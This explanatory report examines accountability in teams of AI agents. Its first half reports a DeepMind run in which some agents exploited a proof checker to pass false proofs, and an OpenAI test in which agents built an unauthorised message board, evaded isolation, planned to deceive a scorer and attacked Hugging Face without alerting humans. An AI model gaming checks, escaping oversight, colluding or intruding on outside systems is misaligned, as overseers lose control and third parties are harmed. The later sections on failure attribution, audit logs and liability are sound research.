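Six researchers at Google DeepMind gave 100 agents 71 mathematical statements to prove. Some of the statements were exercises and others were unproved conjectures. The researchers wanted to see how a large group collaborates, not to test for cheating, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. The agents wrote their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. All the agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro with the same core instructions,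 tbreak reports, but each had a randomly chosen mathematical speciality.

The agents could post on a public board and send one another private messages. When an automatic checker accepted a proof, the system put it in a library that every agent could read and closed the problem to everyone else. The instructions required genuine proofs and ruled out credit for any agent that tried to get around the checker. Agents could also send complaints to the organisers, but nobody read the complaints during the run.

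In the first 57 minutes, the agents solved 37 problems honestly. Then an agent called prover-theta found a flaw in the checker, and over the next 27 minutes the group got false proofs accepted for the other 34. Anyone watching only the number of solved problems would have seen the pace roughly double, from one every 92 seconds to one every 48. The method spread mainly through the library. Agents that opened accepted proofs to learn good techniques found false ones, worked out why the checker had passed them, and copied the method into their own notes.

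| Group | Share | Response to the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Used it despite the rule |
| Converts | 5% | Held back at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to use it and objected |
| Unaware | 62% | Kept working on real proofs and never noticed |

The 14% in The Next Web's headline is the share of all the agents that were exploiters or converts, but most of the agents never knew about the flaw. Of the 38 that did, 14 cheated (37%) and 24 objected. The 37% figure is more useful to a company wondering what its agents would do if they noticed a flaw.

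Honest agents lost because each problem went to whoever submitted first. Suppose the weather company had two coders competing for ten features and paid a fee for the first accepted version of each. The honest coder needs two hours per feature, while the other needs 15 minutes because it skips everything the tests don't check. By the time the honest coder finishes its first feature, the other has finished eight, and it will take the last one too. If the company could cancel those fees and reopen the features once it found the faults, the faster coder would gain much less.

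The agents that switched to cheating gave different reasons. Prover-mu took the threat of no credit seriously until it saw false proofs enter the library, then decided that the threat "now appears to be a bluff". Prover-zeta recorded an ethical dilemma but began cheating faster as the problems ran out. Prover-nu tried to win with real mathematics and gave up after a cheating agent beat it to a problem. Visible enforcement might have kept prover-mu honest. Preventing false proofs from permanently closing problems would probably have mattered more for prover-nu.

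The whistleblowers could complain but had no way to remove a false proof or penalise the agent that submitted it. Prover-beta examined the library, warned three other agents privately, demanded disqualifications and announced a boycott in its research journal. Prover-rho reproduced the flaw on its own files, refused to use it, reported it and left. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, quotes prover-rho's public warning, in which the agent said that all the problems were already gone. A boycott could not slow the cheats, because an agent that stops working leaves more problems for them. Several agents proposed repairs to the checker, including some that had used the flaw themselves.

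Prover-phi demanded that the organisers take credit away from the cheats and reopen the problems. It also guessed that the researchers had planted the open conjectures to test for cheating. The Next Web calls this guess correct, but that is hard to reconcile with its statement that nobody had set out to test for cheating. Whether or not the guess was correct, an agent that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would.

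DeepMind's researchers, quoted by tbreak, call the outcome "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity". They mean that the agents were willing to uphold the rule but had no way to do so. That describes the 24 objectors well, but not the nine agents that cheated without hesitation. Tbreak reports that the same split appeared in independent runs, so it was probably not a fluke, but the case study covers only one model doing one kind of work.

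### A message board that nobody authorised

In July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. The agents had no permission to communicate, and OpenAI meant to isolate each one, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed account of how they organised themselves. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

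The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days, on terms that limited what they could examine and publish. OpenAI set the period under investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that some of their drafting decisions were affected by not wanting to deter developers from inviting outside investigators, but they stand by their conclusions.

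The amount of material was another difficulty. They had about 1,300 records of individual agents, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack, to read most of it. They found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they warn that its summaries may make the group look better coordinated than it was.

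The trouble began with tasks that nobody could complete by the permitted method, which ExploitGym's developers estimate are 30 to 40% of the total. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat and noticed traces of one another. One agent left a message asking for ideas, and three hours later 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, five days after the first message, there were more than 70,000 messages and files.

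The agents soon had the answers they needed, but they believed that a scorer would read their records and reject any answer they had not earned. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and received full marks. Instead, hundreds of them worked on ways to deceive this scorer, which existed only in their own discussions. They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find information about the scorer there.

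### Coordinators, recruiters and volunteers

About ten hours after the board began, a second agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger remaining budget. The founder sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects, reasoning that the newcomer could take over the research. The newcomer, which the investigators call PHASEONE[big], thought that too many agents were duplicating one another's work and started assigning tasks, though nobody had appointed a leader. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active.

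The agents that accepted these tasks often passed parts of them on. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had at some point received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big]. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%. The coordinator therefore influenced many agents it did not write to directly, but it probably did not direct most agents.

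Some experiments could make an agent fail its own task. PHASEONE[big] told certain long-running agents to find volunteers for these, and they approached agents whose budgets had almost run out. Many of the roles therefore seem to have depended on remaining budget, since agents with plenty could organise others and agents with little had less to lose. One exception was an agent with a very large budget, which hesitated to end its run for an experiment until others persuaded it to go ahead.

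The recruiting could be forceful. An agent, KAM1196A, promised to take part in an experiment and then tried to delay it by two hours. Another agent replied that KAM1196A had already spoiled its own chance of a valid score, that the experiment's result would save hundreds of others, and that KAM1196A should keep its promise. KAM1196A apparently went ahead. In an earlier case, a volunteer announced a risky test and never reported back. Within minutes, other agents were warning the group not to repeat the test.

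These volunteers generally believed they had little to lose, because the scorer would reject their answers anyway. They were wrong, and every agent they consulted made the same mistake.

Leadership changed once the attack on Hugging Face started. JAN183411, which had made one of the main breakthroughs, became a coordinator and assigned other agents to parts of the attack, which the agents called lanes. PHASEONE[big] sent a few assignments but lost interest when the attack produced nothing useful for its own plans. Early on July 12, many runs stopped at once, including those of the main coordinators, and activity fell sharply. Losing the coordinators may have contributed to the drop, but so many ordinary members stopped with them that it is impossible to tell how much.

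### Rules for working together

Hundreds of agents used the same files, so they needed ways to avoid undoing one another's work. An agent could declare itself the owner of a file or task, ask others to hold off, or veto a proposal. In one case, the owner of a shared file stopped responding and the file disappeared. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to restore it, because only the owner was supposed to write there. The teammate looked up what the group had done before, announced a countdown to restoring the file, and went ahead when no one vetoed it. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

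Other agents followed the rules in form only. One proposed a riskier action and allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, too short for anyone to respond. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite its request to hold off. A veto on the board worked only if the other agent chose to respect it, whereas the weather company's publishing software enforces the reviewer's rejection.

Communication habits spread by imitation. One agent created a personal mailbox and announced it, but nobody wrote to it. About five hours later, another agent independently had the same idea, and its partners started using mailboxes too. Agents could also post under each other's names, and on July 13 one admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically so that others could verify the sender. At least 19 agents published the keys needed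 for this, but they signed only 429 messages by the end of that day. One agent acted on a signed message apparently without checking the signature.

### How the agents justified joining

Once an agent had shown that it could read files on Hugging Face's systems, participation among active members of the board rose from about 20% to over 90%. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour. Of these, 97 hoped to learn about the scorer and 89 wanted solutions or the records of earlier attempts, while only 25 cited an assignment or division of labour and 21 mentioned helping the group. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely, but if they are roughly right, most agents joined because they expected the attack to be useful, and relatively few because another agent had told them to.

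The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this but continued, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it". It is hard to know whether its peers' example changed its decision or only gave it an excuse. DeepMind's prover-mu drew a more specific lesson from its peers, that nobody punished cheating.

Ethical objections occasionally stopped an agent from acting. An agent with access to a stolen email account asked the board whether it could write to the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the message as manipulation of a real person, and the first one dropped the idea. Both agents were nonetheless part of a group breaking into a company's systems. One agent refused to join the attack, and another stayed but avoided shutting down Hugging Face's machines.

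Wijk and colleagues found that no agent alerted a human and only three to six considered it. These agents' reasons for not reporting included that it was not part of the task and that they saw no obvious way to do it, though none of them looked for one. Some posted their concerns on the message board instead, as if the group were the proper authority.

### Why so few objected at OpenAI

At DeepMind, most of the agents that knew about the cheating objected to it. One reason for the difference may be that each false proof took a problem away from the other agents, which gave honest agents a self-interested reason to complain. At OpenAI, a way to deceive the scorer would have helped every member of the board, and the parties it harmed, OpenAI and Hugging Face, were not there to object. Self-interest cannot explain everything the DeepMind objectors did, because Prover-rho could have used the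 flaw to claim problems and chose to leave instead.

The two groups also formed differently. DeepMind's experiment included all 100 agents from the start, whether or not they were inclined to cheat. At OpenAI, as Anderson points out, an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. Agents that would have objected may never have found the board, so the fact that few agents objected there is weak evidence that the group made honest agents dishonest.

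The comparison also can't show that hidden channels suppress dissent, because the two groups differed in too many other ways. They used different models, DeepMind's agents had an address for complaints, and OpenAI believes that training its agents to work under an orchestrator made them more likely to defer to others. A better comparison would be to repeat DeepMind's experiment with one change, leaving each problem open after an agent had solved it. If the objections disappeared, competition probably caused many of them.

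Research on how harmful ideas spread between agents is also inconclusive. Anderson cites a 2026 study that found the spread easy to contain, but he says this may only show how hard it is to imitate the ideas that would take hold in a real group. He also cites a 2026 study of ideas spreading through subliminal associations, which he expects to be much harder to filter or monitor.

### Whether to restrict communication

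DeepMind's researchers conclude that companies should give agents channels that people can monitor. In a passage quoted by The Indian Express, they argue that depriving agents of legitimate channels "only encourages them to establish unmonitored back-channels". They also want the group to have rules that its members can help set, with penalties that start small and rise for repeated offences. In their experiment, the objectors could detect the false proofs because the library was open to everyone.

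OpenAI's experience supports part of this argument. Its agents were using an unauthorised board in June. On July 6 the company replaced their system, which erased their messages. New agents started work the following evening and were communicating again within 20 hours. The agent that founded the main new board did not know about any earlier one. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports a similar failure, in which agents broke out again two days after staff had cleaned up a compromised system. Clark describes a third case, from mid-June, when agents that were supposed only to read the internet left 18,000 posts on a German wiki. The posts dropped off about a day after OpenAI found out, so closing a channel can work at least for a while.

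Isolation failed in all of these cases, so we can learn little from them about what happens when it holds. Wijk and colleagues judge that the board achieved things that even a very long-lived agent probably could not have done alone. If so, effective isolation would have prevented much of the harm. The Next Web argues that cutting off communication at DeepMind would have removed the agents' ability to audit each other without preventing the cheating. Prover-theta found the flaw by itself, but many of the other agents that cheated learned the method from the library, so fewer would probably have cheated without the library. The auditing also saved none of the 34 problems.

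An open channel is useful only if somebody reads it and can act on it. DeepMind neither read the channel nor acted on it during the run, so its experiment did not test the remedy its researchers recommend. Reading everything may be expensive, since the OpenAI investigation used $400,000 of computing. Agents might also move their conversations elsewhere once they learned that the official channel led to penalties. Anderson warns that shutting down groups tends to leave the most covert and persistent ones, and close monitoring could have the same effect.

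The right choice probably depends on whether the work requires communication. ExploitGym was meant to measure what each agent could do alone, so OpenAI could have isolated its agents more strictly without losing anything. The weather team needed a message board to do its job. Its company could keep the board open to everyone and let any agent's objection suspend a release until a person reviewed it. That would give a whistleblower the power that prover-beta lacked, although an agent that raised false alarms could also hold up good releases.

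## Tracing a failure to an agent

After a bad release, the weather company has to identify which agent caused the failure, and at which step, before it can repair the team. It does this using the logs of what each agent wrote and did. Any reward or penalty for a single agent also depends on this finding.

### Would correcting one step have saved the run?

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, use a counterfactual test to find decisive errors in the log of a failed run. A mistake is decisive if the run would have succeeded with a correct action in its place. The test keeps everything before that step the same and lets the later steps adjust to the correction. A run can contain several decisive errors, and Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest.

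Suppose the weather team's specification correctly lists the new units, but the coder overlooks them and leaves out the conversion. The reviewer has the same specification and approves the code anyway. Correcting either agent's mistake would have protected the customers, so both errors are decisive. The coder's came first, so the coder is the responsible agent.

Tracing a failure to the earliest error is a convention, which *DCFA* (2026) justifies on the grounds that this is the most useful point to repair. *ReCast* (2026) points out that other steps may also contain errors. For example, if a coder agent makes an obvious mistake and a reviewer agent misses it, a company that fixes only the coder will still have a reviewer that misses obvious mistakes.

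Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look instead for the first step after which failure was inevitable. They hold a later agent responsible if its explicit job was to catch the error and it could still have done so. In their example, one agent invents a fact and a verifier fails to notice it two steps later, so the verifier is at fault. Under this rule, the reviewer would be responsible for the missing conversion. If the treasurer had filed the supplier's notice away, as in the first history, the reviewer would have had only the old specification, so the rule would not apply to the reviewer.

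The rule is useful to a company that wants to know why its safeguard failed. It would be a risky basis for penalties, because a coder that was never held responsible for mistakes a reviewer could catch would have little reason to be careful. The two definitions can also lead to different answers for the same log, so accuracy scores based on one are not directly comparable with those based on the other.

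### Degrees of responsibility

Suppose the company adds two more reviewers and publishes a release if at least two of the three approve. The coder leaves out the conversion and all three reviewers approve. If only one had objected, the other two approvals would still have been enough. By the counterfactual test, no reviewer made a decisive error, even though together they could have stopped the release.

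*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) deals with such cases by giving each agent a degree of responsibility, 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make that agent's act decisive. Each reviewer's approval would have decided the outcome if one other reviewer had objected, so k is 1 and each reviewer scores 1/2. Correct code would have prevented the failure without any other change, so the coder's k is 0 and its score is 1.

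| Reviewers' votes | Coder | Each reviewer that approved | Reviewer that objected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three approve | 1 | 1/2 | – | 2.5 |
| Two approve, one objects | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Each score measures how close one agent's act came to making the difference on its own. Several acts can each have made the difference in the same failure, so the scores need not add up to one. The company could split its $100,000 loss in proportion to the scores, with $40,000 for the coder and $20,000 for each reviewer, but nothing in the definition supports that split. Dividing a joint result requires a different method, such as Shapley shares.

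The table also shows that a reviewer's score depends on how the other reviewers vote. Approving a faulty release scores 1/2 if both of the others approve, and 1 if one of them objects. In general, if n reviewers approve and m approvals are enough, each of them scores 1/(1 + n − m). If five approve when two are enough, each scores 1/4. A company could therefore lower every reviewer's score by adding copies of the same model, which would probably miss the same faults.

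In very large groups, the scores are close to zero. If any 100 of the roughly 700 OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face could have carried out the attack, 600 others would have to drop out before one agent's participation became decisive, so each agent would score 1/601.

The degree of responsibility also does not depend on what an agent knew, so Chockler and Halpern define a degree of blame, which is the responsibility an agent should have expected to bear, given its information when it acted. Suppose a reviewer has checked the code carefully, puts the chance of a serious fault at 2% and expects both colleagues to approve. Its degree of responsibility would be 1/2 if the code were faulty, so its degree of blame is 0.02 × 1/2 = 0.01. If it had not read the code, it should have put the chance at 10%, the usual rate of faults, and its degree of blame would be 0.05. It would then be five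 times as blameworthy, with the same degree of responsibility.

### How well automatic methods do

Finding the agent responsible for a failure by reading logs by hand is slow. Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark, Who&When, from 184 failed attempts to answer questions that required research or tools. Of these, 126 came from teams assembled by an algorithm, with logs of up to 10 steps, and 58 came from Magentic-One, a team designed by hand, with logs of up to 130 steps. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure, nearly half an hour per log. Each was unsure about 15 to 30% of their labels, which they then settled by discussion.

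Zhang and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify the agent and the step responsible for each failure. When it read the whole log at once, it named the right agent 53.5% of the time but found the right step only 8.7% of the time on average, which is worse than the 11.6% for random guessing. When it read one step at a time and stopped at the first serious error, it found the right step 14.2% of the time. Neither method achieved both headline results, 53.5% for agents and 14.2% for steps.

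Later methods and models do much better on the same benchmark.

| Method | Short logs: agent | Short logs: step | Long logs: agent | Long logs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, whole log at once | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o, tracing how errors spread | 66.7% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 32.8% |
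| GPT-5.6 Terra, asked directly | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, asked directly | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, asked directly | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

The results for the three newest models come from Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. Judging by their percentages, they used only about 63 short logs and 28 long ones. On the long logs, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 differ by a single log in finding the right step, which is weak evidence of which model is better. The benchmark has been public since 2025, so newer models may have been trained on parts of it.

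*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts at the step where the failure became visible and works backwards through the information each step used. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress. The method selects up to four candidate errors, and the model then judges whether fixing each one would have prevented the failure. On short logs, accuracy in finding the step that caused the failure fell from 50% to 33% without the search for loops.

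With this method, GPT-4o roughly matched models two years newer, so better procedure seems to account for much of the progress. But the method includes rules for borderline cases, such as whether to blame the agent that wrote a plan or the one that carried it out, and these rules may fit this benchmark's conventions better than another company's logs. When Liao and colleagues ran the method on three newer open models, it found the right step in only about 40% of short logs, perhaps because they had developed it with GPT-4o.

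Most of these methods have a model read the log and estimate what a correction would have done, without carrying out the counterfactual test. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) acknowledges that this is an approximation. The estimate could easily be wrong in the weather team's case. A model might predict that correcting the coder would have saved the release, although the operations agent could still have published an older version by mistake.

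Zheng and colleagues also tested whether small models hold more information about the failure than their answers reveal. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify the responsible step from a model's internal activity as it processed the log. On the short logs, the open model Qwen 7B named the right step at most 14% of the time when asked, while the probe found it 48% of the time. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model has the knowledge but does not express it. However, the probe was trained on labelled failures and the model was not. Decisive errors in some systems cluster near the start, so a probe could score well partly by learning where errors usually occur. Comparing the probe with a guess based only on position would show how much this contributes to its score.

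### What fuller records add

Who&When records what agents wrote but leaves out much of what they read. If the weather team's log records only that the reviewer approved the release, nobody can tell whether the reviewer overlooked the new units or never received them. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the Who&When failures from such logs, so some of the benchmark's own labels may be unreliable.

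Chen and colleagues' benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs from three systems, one of which is a single agent whose planning and tool-using parts count as separate components. A program between the agents and their models recorded every request and reply. The records also include each agent's instructions and tools and the system's design. Chen and colleagues then removed parts of the record to see how much each part helped GPT-4o trace the failures. GPT-4o could look through the log with simple tools and had the correct answer to the task.

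| Record available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and system design | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| Everything, plus reruns | 67% | 33% |

The full record raised accuracy in finding the right step from 17% to 30%, more than any single part did. Reruns added only three points. In a rerun, the method steers the agent away from a suspected mistake and checks the next three steps, which tests whether behaviour improves locally but not whether the whole task would have succeeded. Accuracy with the full record dropped from 30% to 26% without the correct answer to the task, which a company investigating a live failure often lacks.

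Early mistakes are the hardest to find, and most of Magentic-One's failures began early. In its logs, the method found 8% of the decisive steps that fell in the first third of a run, 19% of those in the middle third and 52% of those in the last third. By the time an early planning mistake shows, many later steps look wrong as well.

People also find the task difficult. Before discussing their labels, TraceElephant's three annotators had an agreement score of 0.72 on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on which step, where 1 is perfect agreement. When experts disagree about the labels, no method can be expected to match them perfectly.

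*VerifyMAS* (Qiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) focuses on errors that are visible only when the logs of several agents are read together. One agent's messages may look sensible until a reader compares them with what another agent had already reported. The method therefore starts with the type of error. For each type on a fixed list, such as departing from the task, a model decides whether the whole log supports, contradicts or leaves open the claim that some agent made that error. The model looks for the agent responsible only if the log supports the claim.

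Qiao and colleagues measure success with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a method misses real errors or reports false ones. On Aegis-Bench, a collection of logs from six agent frameworks, the method raised GPT-4.1's score from 37.5 to 49.5 for identifying agents and from 20.7 to 28.0 for identifying types of error. On Who&When, it raised the score for types of error from 7.0 to 13.1 but barely changed the score for agents. The score for getting both the agent and the type right stayed below 8 on both benchmarks. Extra training raised this score to about 12 on Aegis-Bench, but it remained near 5 on Who&When, whose logs were not in the training data. The researchers did not test whether the method finds the right step.

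These methods are more useful for finding patterns than for judging single cases. Zhang and colleagues found that all three of their simple methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures in Magentic-One. Suppose the weather team has 60 failures, of which the reviewer caused 30 and the other three agents 10 each. A method that picks the right agent two times in three, and otherwise picks one of the other three at random, would blame the reviewer about 23 times and each of the others about 12 times. The company would correctly conclude that the reviewer needs attention first, but if it fined an agent after every verdict, it would fine the wrong one 20 times out of 60. The pattern would mislead the company too if the method's errors were lopsided, for example if it tended to blame the reviewer when the evidence was unclear.

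### Recording a chain of delegation

The agent that performs a harmful action may be only the last link in a chain. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which agent A passes a task to agent B. B uses a third-party add-on that calls an outside service and receives sensitive data. The log shows B's call but not that A started the task or that B chose the add-on during the run. An investigator would find out which agent carried out the action but not what led to it.

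Suppose the treasurer hires an outside provider to check the wind speed conversion, and the provider hands the check to a subcontractor. To trace what happened, the company needs a log entry for each handover that records who gave the task, who received it, which task it came from, the exact instructions, the permissions granted and the result. If the log shows only the subcontractor's test, the company cannot tell whether the treasurer asked for the wrong test or the provider changed the request.

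Nian and colleagues propose several measures of how complete such records are.

| Measure | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action coverage | Relevant actions that appear in the log | 16 of 20 payments, tests and releases: 80% |
| Record fidelity | Required details that survive for each recorded action | 4 of 5 details on average: 80% |
| Phase coverage | Stages of the run that appear, including retries and approvals | 6 of 8 stages: 75% |
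| Attribution completeness | Actions with an unbroken chain of responsibility | 9 of 20 actions: 45% |
| Chain depth | Average number of links recovered | 2.5 links |

A log can score well on one measure and badly on another. In the example, 80% of the actions appear in the log, but the company can trace fewer than half back to whoever ordered them. Retries matter because a final approval can look routine when it isn't. If the reviewer rejected the same code three times before approving it, a log that keeps only the last attempt omits the rejections, which are the most suspicious part.

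One missing detail in a log can make a rule impossible to check. The company forbids releases without approval, but if its log never records who approved a release, the investigator cannot tell whether anyone broke the rule. Nian and colleagues treat this outcome as a third possible verdict, alongside compliance and violation. Before the company decides what to log, it should therefore write down the questions it may need to answer.

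The log must also stay intact until someone reads it. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection. At the lowest level, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. An append-only log prevents deletion and reordering. In a hash-chained log, each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so changing one entry breaks the links after it. Digital signatures let an outsider verify the entries without trusting the company's own system. In their tests, checking actions before they happen and keeping tamper-evident records of them added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, so speed is a poor reason to omit these measures. Records that agents write about their own work may still be false, even if they are protected from later changes.

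### When every step was reasonable

Suppose the weather company promises that its forecasts will never be more than 60 minutes old. The coder stores the supplier's data for up to 30 minutes to reduce the number of paid requests. The operations agent stores finished pages for up to 40 minutes to keep the service running at busy times. Each delay is within the limit, but together they can make a forecast 70 minutes old, and a crane operator misses a storm warning as a result.

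Under the counterfactual test, both agents have a degree of responsibility of 1, because a shorter delay at either step would have prevented the failure. But Zhang and colleagues' definition applies only to mistakes, and neither agent made one by the standard it was given. If the two agents made their changes at the same time, there is also no earliest step to choose, because the definition assumes that only one agent acts at each step.

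The annotators of Who&When had to name one responsible agent for every failure. The benchmark's accuracy figures therefore don't measure how a method would handle a failure that no single agent caused, and a method developed on those labels would probably name one agent anyway. If a failure came from the combination of a delay set by a coder agent and another set by an operations agent, blaming the coder might lead the company to shorten the first delay. That would solve the problem only until the operations agent lengthened the second.

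When an outcome arises from agents' joint behaviour, Nian and colleagues suggest recovering the network of interactions between the agents instead of a single chain of delegation. In this case the network would show two delays on the same path to the customer. Somebody would then have to set a time limit for the whole path, which is harder when the agents belong to different owners. Reid and colleagues warn that failures between such agents can fall outside any one organisation's controls. The weather company, however, sets both agents' instructions, so it can divide the 60 minutes between them.

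## Which people and companies answer for the team

Suppose the weather company traces the missing conversion to the reviewer. The reviewer owns nothing, so the building firms need a person or company to repay their $100,000. Several contributed to the release: the weather company, the developer of the model, the seller of the software around it, and the supplier that changed its units.

### Many hands, learning machines and the nearest human

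In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. He argued for judging each official by what that person did and knew, rather than blaming whoever is at the top or everyone together. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to software in 1996. One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s after programming errors, missing safety locks and poor testing.

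Responsibility at the weather company is also spread across several people. One employee wrote the treasurer's instructions without mentioning technical notices. Another gave the reviewer no access to suppliers' letters, and a manager decided that a weekly summary was enough. Each choice was defensible, and each employee can truthfully say that the release would have been fine if a colleague had chosen differently.

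Learning machines add another difficulty, which the philosopher Andreas Matthias called the responsibility gap in 2004. He holds that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it. A machine that learns follows rules that its maker did not write and its operator cannot fully predict, so neither is responsible. Since the machine cannot bear responsibility either, nobody does. In the weather team's case, the developer could say that it never saw the specification, and the company could say that it had no reason to expect this mistake from the coder.

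The company's excuse is weak because it knew that about one in ten of the coder's releases contained a serious fault. It could not predict this particular error, but we usually hold people responsible for harm of a kind they could foresee. A gap in responsibility is more plausible for the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face to learn about a scorer that did not exist. But OpenAI had learned in June that its agents were leaving thousands of posts on an outside website, so it could have foreseen part of what happened.

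Blame can also fall on someone who had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that collapses to protect the passengers. In her account, the human operator absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the reputation of the automated system. Her cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447.

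Suppose the weather company hires a release manager who must approve every release. If the coder proposes 120 small releases a day, the manager has four minutes to review each one in an eight-hour shift. The manager is still recorded as the approver of any faulty release that goes out.

Reid and colleagues explain that such checks become less effective because reviewers come to trust automated output and, when requests are constant, approve them by reflex. They recommend a maximum workload for each reviewer, the power to stop or reverse an agent's actions, and tests with planted faults. These tests could also help to decide who is to blame. If the release manager catches nine in ten planted faults with plenty of time but only three in ten at the normal pace, the company that set the pace is more to blame than the manager.

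### Payment without blame

Even if no one is to blame for a harm, a person or company may still be liable, meaning legally required to pay for it. Under strict liability, a manufacturer pays for injuries caused by its defective product even if it took every reasonable precaution. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs that its employees commit at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Neither rule requires that anyone at the weather company could have predicted the missing conversion.

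The rule that applies depends partly on whether a court treats the agents as a product or a service. Gabison and Xian note that software has features of both, and that more autonomous agents resemble services. A service provider is usually judged on whether it took reasonable care. The weather company could fail that test by choosing a reviewer without checking its record (negligent hiring) or by not monitoring it afterwards (negligent supervision). If the system is too opaque to show whether the provider took care, a court may infer carelessness from the harm itself, which brings the result close to strict liability.

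This reply to Matthias works well for compensation but less well for the other half of accountability, the duty to explain what happened. Nissenbaum favoured strict liability for defective consumer software but warned against confusing liability with accountability. If the weather company's insurer compensated the building firms, they still wouldn't know whether the next forecast will be right.

### The deployer, the contributors or the group

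The simplest rule is that the deployer always answers for the team. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, derives a version of this rule from the principle that an independent agent can make promises only about its own behaviour, so whoever receives something from another agent is responsible for deciding whether to rely on it. If a model proposes some code, the agent's software decides whether to use it, and the agent's owner is ultimately responsible for the agent. The building firms could therefore claim from the company that sold them the forecast, without needing to know which model the coder used.

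The problem with this derivation is that the firms that built the agents also received something. Burgess gives the end user final responsibility for choosing to use the service, although he also expects the agent to shield that user from harm. If the power to refuse were the only test, the firms would bear part of a loss they had no practical way to foresee. A better reason to hold the deployer liable is that it set the agents' permissions, profits from their work and can switch them off.

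Even on that basis, the rule has a weakness, because a model's developer has less reason to fix a flaw if only its customers pay for the damage. Gabison and Xian similarly point out that if liability falls only on the orchestrator, nobody has a reason to improve the agents under it. Economists who study law tend to favour holding liable whoever can prevent the accident most cheaply. That may be the developer, which can fix the flaw once for every customer. A deployer could try to pass the cost back through its contract, but a small weather company is unlikely to get a large AI developer to agree to that.

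Dividing liability by contribution would give every company a reason to take care, but Gabison and Xian say that courts dislike this method because the shares are complex to estimate. Suppose the two agents whose delays made a forecast 70 minutes old had belonged to different companies. One agent added 30 minutes and the other 40, so a court could make the first company pay about $43,000 of a $100,000 loss and the second about $57,000. But a shorter delay by either agent would have prevented the harm, so an equal split would be just as defensible.

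The third approach treats the group itself as one agent, as the law treats a firm. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit defended the idea in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. They argue partly that a group's judgement can differ from that of most of its members. Suppose three reviewers judge whether a release has the right units and whether its data is fresh, and each wants to publish only if it passes both tests.

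| | Units right? | Data fresh? | Publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second reviewer | Yes | No | No |
| Third reviewer | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the team votes on each check and publishes when both pass, it will publish a release that two of its three reviewers would have rejected. Those two can truthfully say they judged the release unfit. List and Pettit argue from cases like this that a group can hold views, and bear responsibility, in its own right. In this example, though, the company chose the voting rule, so there is a human decision to examine before anyone blames the group.

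List returned to the subject in an interview with Franklin and Rachman, *Q&A* (2026). He says that to count as an agent, a group must represent its surroundings, have goals, and be able to act on its surroundings to pursue those goals. A crowd moving through a public square does not qualify. The weather team arguably does, in a limited sense, because its message board and logs hold a shared representation of the service, it has a joint objective, and it can publish forecasts and pay suppliers. Sellers that merely match one another's prices seem more like the crowd.

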